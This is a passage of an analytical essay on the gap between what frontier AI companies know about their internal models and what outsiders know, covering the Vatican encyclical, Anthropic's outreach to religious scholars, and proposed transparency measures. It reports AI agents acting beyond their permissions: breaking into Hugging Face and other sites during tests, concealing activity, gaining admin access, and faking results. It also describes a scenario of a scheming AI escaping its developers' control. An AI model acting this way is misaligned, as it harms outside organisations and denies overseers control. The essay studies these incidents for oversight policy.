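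The Vatican has also heard from researchers outside the companies. From July 14 to 16, it hosted a summit on AI and nuclear disarmament at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome, as Adibuah (2026) reports in *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*. On October 30, Leo met participants in another gathering, organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life.

Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, attended the October gathering and describes it in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). At a small private meeting before the audience with the pope, he spoke after the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Valérie Pisano of the Canadian AI institute Mila. Tegmark suggested what "the commission" might put forward. Marcus agreed with Russell that the industry's current path is untenable, and with Pisano that people too readily treat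 it as inevitable.

None of these four speakers works for a frontier AI company, so they could criticize the industry freely but probably knew little about its unreleased models. The meeting took place six days before METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. By Marcus's account, all four were unhappy with the industry's direction, so the Vatican may have heard a narrower range of opinion than a good sample of independent researchers would have given.

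### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo's letter, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), is an encyclical, one of the highest forms of papal teaching. He signed it on May 15, 2026, and presented it ten days later. In it, he calls for AI to be "disarmed". Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* explains that he means freeing AI from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", not rejecting AI.

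A company that understands its models better than anyone else could claim that only its staff are competent to decide how to use them. Leo argues that competence alone does not give them the right to decide. In paragraph 161, he writes that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including knowledge.

Leo came closer to asking for access to companies' records, rather than just to useful knowledge, in his address of October 30, published in Italian by the Holy See as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). Citing paragraphs 105 and 107 of the encyclical, he called for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about developing and using AI. People can't challenge decisions they don't know about, so companies would have to disclose much more about internal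 models than California or New York requires. His five points do not specify which records companies should share, or with whom.

Leo is much more definite about whether AI has experiences. In paragraph 99, he writes that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He adds that they do not mature through relationships, know from within what love, work and friendship mean, or have a moral conscience.

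He doesn't claim to know how the models work, and he acknowledges that even the people who train them don't fully understand them. One of those people quoted that observation back to him at the presentation. His denial seems to rest on his view of what a person is rather than on laboratory results. A skeptic could reply that nobody should be so sure what a system lacks when even its builders don't understand it.

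### A request for informed critics

The Vatican invited Anthropic to the presentation because the company appeared to put ethics first. *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical* (Hale, 2026) reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny first asked Dario Amodei, who declined, and that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah went in his place. Olah leads the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models.

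*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026) is a speech that Anthropic published. Olah began by admitting that every frontier company, including his own, has incentives that sometimes conflict with doing the right thing. He listed commercial survival, the wish to stay at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He said the world therefore needs people outside those incentives, and asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing."

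The speech gave such critics little to evaluate. Olah said his team had found evidence of introspection in AI models, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease," but he gave no examples. A state that functionally mirrors fear is a pattern inside the model that has some of the same effects as fear in people, perhaps making the model more cautious. The model may feel nothing, and Olah said he didn't know what the findings meant.

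Critics would need different information for each of the three questions that Olah put to the Church. He first asked how to support workers displaced by AI and share the gains with poor countries. Economists can study jobs and wages from public data, but the companies learn earlier which tasks their next models can take over, and they know how people in each country use the current ones.

Olah's second question was how people and families can flourish when AI is everywhere. He mentioned parents who worry about their children's minds. Researchers can survey families, but only the companies have full records of how often a teenager uses a chatbot at night, or what staff did after noticing a problem. Companies have good privacy reasons not to share the conversations, so critics would need summaries they could trust.

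The third question was about the nature of AI models. A critic would need to see Olah's experiments, including any that found nothing, and know how Anthropic trained Claude to talk about itself. A company can train a model to claim feelings or to deny them, so what the model says is poor evidence of whether it has them. Researchers can study the internals of open-weight models without permission, which helps with general questions about AI but doesn't show what happens inside Claude.

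To tell a company that it is failing at safety, a critic would also need incident records and evidence of whether staff follow the company's rules. Even METR has seen only part of this information. A bishop making this criticism would need at least an adviser who had read the records.

Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar and former computer engineer, wrote a Jewish ethical critique of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave (Navon, *Claude's Constitution*, April 12, 2026). Anthropic had asked for feedback. Navon could assess the constitution's principles because the company had published them, but he could not have learned from the document whether Claude obeys it while working inside Anthropic.

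### Private meetings with religious scholars

Olah started contacting religious thinkers in the fall of 2025. In late March 2026, about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders spent two days at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, according to a *Washington Post* story that Business Report (2026) republished. Staff wanted advice on Claude's moral and spiritual development. One participant, the head of the organization AI and Faith, told *Scientific American* that staff said the questions had "become too big for us".

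Visitors also saw disagreement among the staff, which an outsider could not have learned about from a system card. Some staff did not want to rule out that they were making a creature to whom they owed a moral duty, while others found this way of thinking unhelpful. A participant described both views in the *Post* story, excerpted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development*.

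Anthropic soon consulted people outside Christianity too. On May 19 it said it had held discussions with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, as quoted in OSV News' *What Is Anthropic?* *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that the company has also consulted the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda.

OpenAI has taken part in at least one such event, a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York in the spring that representatives of both companies attended. According to Gizmodo, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint organizations took part, including the New York Board of Rabbis and the Sikh Coalition.

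The fullest account of Anthropic's private meetings is a September 29 *New York Times* article by the paper's religion correspondent, Elizabeth Dias. The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted it as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Dias interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers involved in the meetings. She reports that Anthropic brought in dozens of scholars from around the world, and that many had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering its unpublished research. The company also insisted that key parts of many conversations stay confidential.

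According to Dias, Anthropic held the meetings to learn how to apply religious moral wisdom to its models and to raise the possibility that the models are conscious. Navon attended one in April, where Olah tried to convince his guests that models can show something like feelings. Navon sat next to Olah at dinner that day and concluded about the hosts, "They're relating to it like a conscious being." Many of the thinkers told Dias that they had arrived skeptical. Some stayed uneasy, but many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few were persuaded.

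The scholars may have changed their minds because the evidence was good. But Anthropic had chosen both the evidence and the guests, and other experts can't evaluate research that the company has not published. Around the same time, Olah was telling people privately that AI might help make biological weapons within 12 or 18 months, a forecast that a theologian who heard it could not have checked either.

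Dias reports that Olah saw an advance copy of the encyclical a few days before the presentation. Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* quotes Dias's article as saying that Olah was "so alarmed" by the pope's position on AI consciousness that he proposed pulling Anthropic out of the event. According to Dias, when the delegation reached the Vatican, Olah and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. Hale adds that two participants were the source for this.

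Hale's description of the lobbying as an attempt to edit Church doctrine is probably too strong. Leo had signed the encyclical on May 15, before the delegation arrived, so there was little left to edit, and the quoted words describe a request to consider a possibility. Olah may have been thinking of what the Church would teach next. Leo did not change his position, and he repeated paragraph 99 in October.

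Anthropic has described its outreach as an effort to make AI a positive force in the world. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that Olah disagreed with the pope but decided to support the presentation, and felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. That sense of responsibility explains why he spoke to the advisers, but not why the audience in the hall heard nothing about the disagreement. In his speech, he asked only for "ongoing discernment" on the nature of AI models.

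### Candor or influence?

The meetings are arguably both candid and useful. Religious leaders met the people who build Claude, heard them disagree and learned about research that most outsiders have not seen. Olah told a worldwide audience that his company's incentives might lead it astray, which few executives do. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended the March meeting, would not have said a year earlier that Anthropic cared about religious ethics. But the staff's questions struck her as genuine, according to an essay from the Cosmos Institute.

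Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, thought Olah was "probably the right person" to invite from the industry, according to the center's *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?* Green is not entirely detached. Earlier in the year, he and several other Catholic scholars filed a court brief supporting Anthropic after the Trump administration had ordered agencies to stop using its technology, the center's *What is Anthropic?* reports. But he may simply have agreed with the company both times.

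Other observers see the meetings as an attempt to influence religious leaders. The theologian David Decosimo complained on X that Anthropic courted them under nondisclosure agreements "all while wining & dining them to the max." Guests at the April dinner ate at an expensive restaurant and took home a handwritten note, a coffee mug and a bound copy of Claude's constitution. Hale points out that many theologians are not used to such luxury. He thinks Olah acted in good faith, but he also thinks AI companies know little about the traditions they consult. He writes that one company's main contact for Catholics did not know what an encyclical was and kept calling the pope Leo XII.

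The mug and the dinner probably matter less than the nondisclosure agreements. METR also accepted confidentiality, but it could tell readers when important evidence was missing. A scholar who changes their mind because of a confidential experiment may be able to share the new opinion but not the reason for it. The scholar's congregation then hears a company's argument from someone it trusts and cannot evaluate that argument.

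What Anthropic would gain is less clear. Gizmodo describes Olah's stance as the company's party line, which neither asserts nor rules out that Claude is conscious. Talk of a conscious Claude makes the product sound remarkable, and appearing beside the pope is good for any company's reputation. But if the public came to believe that Claude could suffer, it might demand limits on how Anthropic trains, sells and retires its models, so a company that cared only about profit would have reason to avoid the subject.

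Both views are partly right, and a meeting can be both candid and persuasive. Churches can reduce the risk by hearing from more than one side, as the Vatican did when it invited Olah in May and some of the industry's critics in October.

### Which moral judgments need inside information?

Many of Leo's judgments about AI would not change even if he learned everything the companies know, but others could turn out to be wrong because of facts the companies have.

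| Leo's judgment | Facts that could change it | Where those facts are |
|---|---|---|
| People must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and force | None for the principle. Whether people really control a given system is a technical matter | Armies, governments and their suppliers |
| The benefits of AI should reach those most in need | None for the principle. Who benefits now is an economic matter | Mostly public data, with some usage data inside companies |
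| AI systems should not be legal persons | How such a status would affect responsibility for harm | Mostly public |
| AI systems do not undergo experiences | Depends on what experience requires | Inside companies for closed models, open to anyone for open-weight ones |
| Fears of AI going rogue are not "fake news" | Incidents and test results | Partly public, partly inside companies |
| A reliable system is worth more than a powerful one that nobody can control | None for the comparison. Whether companies can control their newest models is a technical matter | Mainly inside companies |
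| AI's future is not predetermined | Whether companies could slow down or change course | Partly public, partly inside companies |

The dispute between Leo and Olah is about the fourth judgment, and inside information would settle only part of it. If experience requires a living body, no discovery about Claude's inner workings could show that it feels anything. If the right kind of information processing is enough, Olah's unpublished results could matter a great deal. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, and although Anthropic's staff know more than the pope about what happens inside Claude, they have no special insight into that question.

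Religious thinkers also disagree about this. In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026), Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone warned that people who ascribe consciousness and a soul to AI risk turning an instrument into an idol. Navon, also an Orthodox rabbi, wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness.

In October Leo argued that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity". His objection would apply whether or not an AI system was conscious, since a corporation is already a legal person without having any feelings.

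Judgments about AI going rogue depend on facts. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that Leo contradicted President Trump on September 28, telling reporters on a flight home from France that such fears were not "fake news". Public evidence, including the July attack on Hugging Face and the unauthorized actions in UK AISI's test, was enough to support him. Dulle's *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe* (2026) reports that he also said he was not "in panic mode" but that "we can't just sit back". To say how likely a catastrophe is, or which company should stop, he would need evidence that the companies have not published.

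The Holy See probably knows less about any particular model than the US government, which has tested several before release. After the encyclical, Shlomit Wagman (2026) suggested in an opinion piece that the Vatican and the technology industry might agree because both know something that governments don't. Leo and Olah do agree that companies under commercial pressure need outside critics, but anyone can conclude that from the incentives, without inside knowledge.

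Churches can also state some judgments conditionally. A pope who teaches that no company should use a model it can't control does not need to know whether Anthropic can control its newest one. The company then has to show that it can, and the teaching still applies when the next model is released.

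## What harm does the information gap do?

Legislators, security teams and rival companies usually have to act on what they believe AI can do now, unlike a church, which can word a moral rule so that it still applies when the models change. If those beliefs are wrong, the information gap can cause harm in at least four ways, each of which requires several things to happen.

| Harm | What has to happen | Status in December 2026 |
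|---|---|---|
| Late or mistaken policy | Outsiders misjudge AI because they lack inside information. Officials act on the misjudgment. Better information would have changed their decision | Outsiders did misjudge the pace. It is plausible that the gap led to worse policy |
| Undetected accidents | An internal model does something harmful. The company misses it or keeps quiet. People who could have limited the damage learn of it late | Observed, with limited damage so far. Permanent loss of control is speculative |
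| Concentration of power | A company uses AI to pull far ahead and keeps its best models for itself. It gains economic or political power before anyone can respond | Speculative, though AI is probably speeding up research |
| Races driven by guesses | A company can't see how far along a rival is. It assumes the rival is close and cuts safety work. The rival does the same | Plausible |

### Late or mistaken policy

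Most forecasts underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who heard them predict a development in six months and expected it to take six to 18 would have done pretty well.

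Some of the errors were huge. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

Company leaders may have known more because they could see unreleased results, but insiders' information is only a few months ahead of everyone else's, and many of the forecasting errors were much larger than that. Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Hearing the companies' news two or three months early would have corrected little of that error.

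Some outsiders also made accurate forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, was among the most accurate, and events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it projected. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI about a year earlier.

Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting AI progress that was too slow, and he could have avoided both with public information. He gave too much weight to the chance that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would return to the older trend. He also misread benchmark scores. At low scores, progress tends to multiply a score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

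Working in the industry doesn't by itself seem to change people's beliefs about AI much. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the beliefs of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals on its panel of experts and superforecasters. This is weak evidence about company leaders, because few people in the industry can use unreleased frontier models. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

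Leaders also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and the same predictions would have scored badly if progress had slowed. Anthropic's inside information did not help it foresee the Riemann proof. Leaders' belief in fast progress probably explains most of their advantage, but they had better grounds for that belief than outsiders because they could see from unreleased models that the faster trend was continuing.

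Slow forecasts do harm only if they lead to worse decisions. The best candidate for such a decision is California's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies. Eight members of Congress had written to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

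State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Better information in 2024 might have changed some minds, but missing information about AI was not decisive for Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who say they still don't regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

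### Accidents inside companies

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible. The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
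|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was exchanging messages with others, and agents were reaching the internet, without permission |
| June 27 | On-call staff at OpenAI | A security alert led them to the agents' messages. They let the test continue |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face | An AI system had broken into its servers |
| July 16 | The public, from Hugging Face | The attack had happened, but nobody knew whose AI was responsible |
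| July 20 | OpenAI | Its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | The public, from OpenAI | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack during an internal test |
| July 28 | The public, from OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release |
| August 26 | The public, from OpenAI, METR and Redwood | OpenAI had missed warning signs in May and June |
| September 4 | The public, from independent researchers and Reuters | OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring |

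In its notice, Hugging Face wrongly guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI did not suspect its own test at first either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

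OpenAI's first public account was somewhat flattering. It credited the company's security team with discovering the activity internally but did not say when (OpenAI, 2026). The alert that started the investigation came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

Information had also failed to spread inside OpenAI. The company later admitted that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the agents' message board. Outsiders therefore could not have learned everything just by asking the people in charge.

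*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's admission, outsiders still did not know the exact date of the attack, how the models had worked together or which internal controls had failed. The August reports supplied much of this information, but OpenAI's report did not include the instructions it had given the agents.

METR and Redwood left out a larger question, whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew. They had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how effectively it had responded. According to Mission Local, they also looked only at events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May sightings. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions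 by October 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

Seetharaman and Satter reported the German hijacking on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The researchers who exposed the hijacking soon found traces of what seemed to be OpenAI's agents on several more sites, according to Fortune (2026).

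It is hard to say how much damage earlier disclosure would have prevented, but Anthropic's experience gives some idea. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic started checking 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organizations the company had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

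OpenAI's disclosure exposed accidents at Anthropic within three days. If OpenAI had published what it saw in May in early June, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly, the victim of the earliest incident might have heard about it more than a month sooner. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta disclosed a similar break-in during a test run by the same outside contractor, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

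Undetected accidents have already happened, though the known damage is modest. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a far worse scenario. A company doesn't know that its AI is "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It puts the AI to work on AI research, or even uses it to replace safety researchers. The AI needs computing power and access to internal systems for this work, and uses both to pursue its own goals until the company can no longer control it.

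Parts of this scenario resemble what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents concealed some of their activity and gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they had a lasting goal of their own. Staff also stopped them and regained control. For Apollo's scenario to come true, an AI would have to keep up its deception under much closer monitoring than OpenAI had in July, and perhaps through several generations of models.

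### Concentration of power

Stix and colleagues also describe a scenario in which the AI works as intended and the danger comes from its owner. AI researchers are among the industry's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that automates their work can build a better AI, which then does better research, so the leading company's lead grows. The company stops selling its best model because selling it would help rivals.

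Apollo suggests that such a company could gain power without anyone outside detecting or restraining it, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, co-wrote the paper.

AI is probably speeding up research, at least at Anthropic. The rest of the scenario has not happened. OpenAI is close behind Anthropic, and both companies still release new models.

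The least convincing claim is that nobody would notice a company automating its research. The company would need enormous data centers and a lot of money to pay for them, and outsiders can see both. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion a year by September 2026, well above the $38 billion that *AI 2027* had projected for the largest AI company.

A company could more easily hide a particular ability. For a time, only Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses their models had found in widely used cryptography. They told the US government, but a company that wanted power could have kept such a discovery secret and used it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public evidence on whether companies used their internal models with little scrutiny. The information gap makes their scenario harder to confirm or rule out.

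### Races driven by guesses about rivals

Safety work takes time, and a company that fears its rivals has a reason to skip some of it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It might have been slower to do so if it had believed a competitor was about to overtake it.

Suppose a company can delay its next model by three months for safety work. If it hurries, its expected loss from accidents is 20. If it waits, it loses 50 when a rival is close behind and nothing when the rival is far away. The company should hurry if it thinks the chance that a rival is close behind is above 40%, because at 40% the expected loss from waiting is also 20.

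A company that sees a 60% chance that its rival is close will hurry. If the rival was far behind, the company took the risk for nothing, and better information would have prevented this. But a company that puts the chance at 30% will wait, and learning that its rival was close would make it hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger similarly rises when teams know more about each other's progress. More openness therefore doesn't reliably make a race safer.

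Wrong guesses have driven an arms race before. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own program. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles.

AI companies probably guess better than that. Their researchers share gossip, and their public models show roughly where each company stands. Anthropic announced its delay in training a new model eight days after OpenAI published results for an unreleased one. Anthropic may have delayed for unrelated reasons, but knowing more about its rival did not stop it from slowing down. The companies clearly compete on speed, but there is no public case of one cutting safety work because it overestimated a rival.

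### Does a lag of a few months matter?

Skeptics can fairly reply that most institutions are too slow to use earlier information. California's SB 53 took effect 15 months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Hearing about a new model two months earlier would hardly have mattered to a process that long.

Public models also show the direction of progress quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters surveyed about 2025 mostly came close. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 60% on simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Experts and superforecasters can also learn from what they see. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that members of the forecasting panel raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to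 spring 2026.

This argument is convincing for ordinary legislation while progress is steady, but weaker for emergencies. Epoch AI's forecasters did worst on Cybench, a hacking test, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Hacking was also the ability that alarmed governments in 2026. The US government acted on it fairly fast. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, and President Trump signed an order on early government access to such models eight weeks later, on June 2.

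Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks before the announcement. If officials learned of it only when the public did, they didn't know about it for 42 of the 98 days between the start of internal use and the order, or 43%. Six weeks would be only about a tenth of the time between Newsom's veto and SB 53 taking effect.

Calling the gap a lag also assumes that the company will eventually release the model. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders who waited for a release would never have been able to test it, and testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model involved, would not have shown them what OpenAI's staff had seen in May.

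Even slow institutions need to know when the pace of progress changes, because they write rules for models that don't exist yet. On Anthropic's older trend, its models would gain about 31 points on AECI during the two years a law might take. At METR's central estimate of the recent pace, they would gain 59. A legislator who missed the change would prepare for models 28 points too weak, a gap of more than five model generations. At the low end of METR's range, where the pace is 1.1 times the old one, the error would be about three points.

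Outsiders are more likely to miss such a change when internal models help build their successors, because the change starts inside the company, as it did at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist has argued that AI's growing role in its own development makes oversight more urgent, according to Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026).

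## What would narrow the gap, and at what cost?

Outsiders learn late about changes that start inside an AI company unless the company reports them, lets someone in to look, or has to hold back its new model while others catch up. Researchers and company leaders have made detailed proposals for all three, and these differ a lot in who would learn something and how soon.

### Reports on internal models

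Charnock and colleagues list what they think a company should report about the models its staff use. They sort it into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Governance covers who may use a model, what they may use it for, and how the company responds when something goes wrong. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details in confidence.

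They prefer a separate report to an extra chapter in the system card. A system card comes out only when a company releases a model, so it could miss research that doesn't feed into a particular product.

The example below follows their questions for an imaginary company whose staff use a model called Heron, while the public has an older one called Finch. All the figures are made up.

| Category | Public summary | Confidential details |
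|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Heron is a new model, not a version of Finch. It is slightly better at writing and much better at finding flaws in software | Heron solves 71% of a set of research tasks, and Finch solves 52%. Heron accounts for 45% of the computing power that staff use to run models |
| Usage | Staff use Heron to write code, run experiments and produce training data. It often works for several hours without guidance | A human expert reviews 30% of the changes to the training system. Another model reviews the rest |
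| Safety mitigations | The company logs everything Heron does, and a second model watches for suspicious behavior | Testers tried 200 times to get Heron past the second model and succeeded six times. Two of the weaknesses remain |
| Governance | Heron may not change its own weights or read customers' data. A safety team reviews every incident | 640 employees can use Heron. It twice entered systems it had no permission to use, and staff stopped it within an hour |

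A legislator could use much of this without technical training. From the first line, hospitals and banks would learn that better hacking tools may be on their way. Anyone can see why it matters that a person checks fewer than a third of the changes to the training system. Charnock and colleagues include that share among the four facts they would ask for first. The others are how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards apply to the internal models, and which worrying behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond. For now they let companies decide which details to publish, so the 30% figure might or might not be made public.

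An outsider can't confirm the 30% from the report alone. Charnock and colleagues admit this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold a written claim against them. That deterrent works only if someone discovers that the claim was false. Such reports can also reward a company for not testing its controls. The company that tried 200 times to fool its own monitoring has six failures to explain, and would have none if it had never tried. They also acknowledge this danger, and the chance that a company will excuse weak controls by pointing to a rival's weaker ones.

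Most of the cost would probably come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a reporting process. Charnock and colleagues don't estimate the cost in money or staff. Later reports could reuse material from system cards and from the quarterly summaries that state laws require.

A fixed 90-day schedule would sometimes be too slow. If Anthropic had filed a report just before its staff started using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, the next one would have been due around May 25, seven weeks after the company announced the model. Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change, which the company would decide. Charnock and colleagues discuss the option of requiring an update whenever a change undermines the company's last published safety argument.

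### Letting outsiders in

An evaluator working inside the company could check the 30% figure. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which Charnock also co-wrote, recommends that evaluators stay in the company continuously, publish a detailed report at least once a quarter and have a clear way to raise the alarm. The evaluators would start with how the company monitors its AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and how well it has aligned its models.

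Anthropic's arrangement with METR is close to this. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, though it could veto publication of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to assess a model's risks each time they start training it or using it internally, and publicly report serious incidents. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and the government could block internal use as well as release. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports all of this.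 He expects disputes over decisions to block a model because the science of measuring these risks is immature, but he would still rather the government decide than the companies.

The hardest thing to supply may be people. Teams of six at five companies would need 30 qualified evaluators, who are already scarce.

In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney argue for more oversight of internal models, which they regard as both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. They want outsiders, including policymakers, to see more of these models, and they want better protection against hackers, rival companies and hostile states. Officials with access from the first day of internal use could learn of a dangerous ability well before a review of a nearly finished product begins.

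One drawback of government access is that officials then have secrets to guard. The public might also learn nothing, and a government that alone knows what the best models can do has an advantage over its own citizens as well as over other countries. *Model access for third-parties* expresses slight concern about this.

That post is mainly about outside researchers. Its author thinks they should be able to use the best models on nearly the same terms as company staff. The many candidates include METR, UK AISI, university groups, grantmakers and engineers who build defenses against hacking, though giving access to three to five of them might bring most of the benefit. The author thinks equal access might be worth more to these groups than having ten times as many staff.

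Every outsider with access could leak information. One commenter thought the added risk could be small if there were perhaps a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access. The commenter also expected companies to build more secure tools to avoid relying on trust in every employee, and outsiders could use the same tools.

Outside access to frontier models was uneven in mid-2026. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards to test, but a commenter wrote that Apollo Research could not use Fable without its strict filters on AI research. Security researchers could apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic for fewer restrictions, but the commenter knew of no such program for people who study AI. Some commenters thought evaluators should keep any special access quiet so that other groups would not press the companies for it. Secrecy might persuade a company to grant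 more access, but it would leave everyone else unsure how much an evaluator can test.

Using a model doesn't show how the company uses it, so access of this kind can't replace reports or embedded evaluators.

METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Informing the public matters because most of the arrangements above would give the best evidence to a few officials or evaluators. Cotra gave a good reason in September for sharing that evidence more widely. When companies report good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on the tests. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model is aligned and publishes only that verdict, other researchers have little chance of noticing the mistake.

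The most extreme proposal is "total research transparency", part of a plan by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that, roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. This would leave almost no gap, but also few trade secrets. A country that did this alone would hand its lead to its rivals, so the idea makes sense only as part of such an agreement.

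### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Under most of these proposals, a company could still use its newest model as soon as it was ready, but Amodei, Patel and Brinton would each restrict that.

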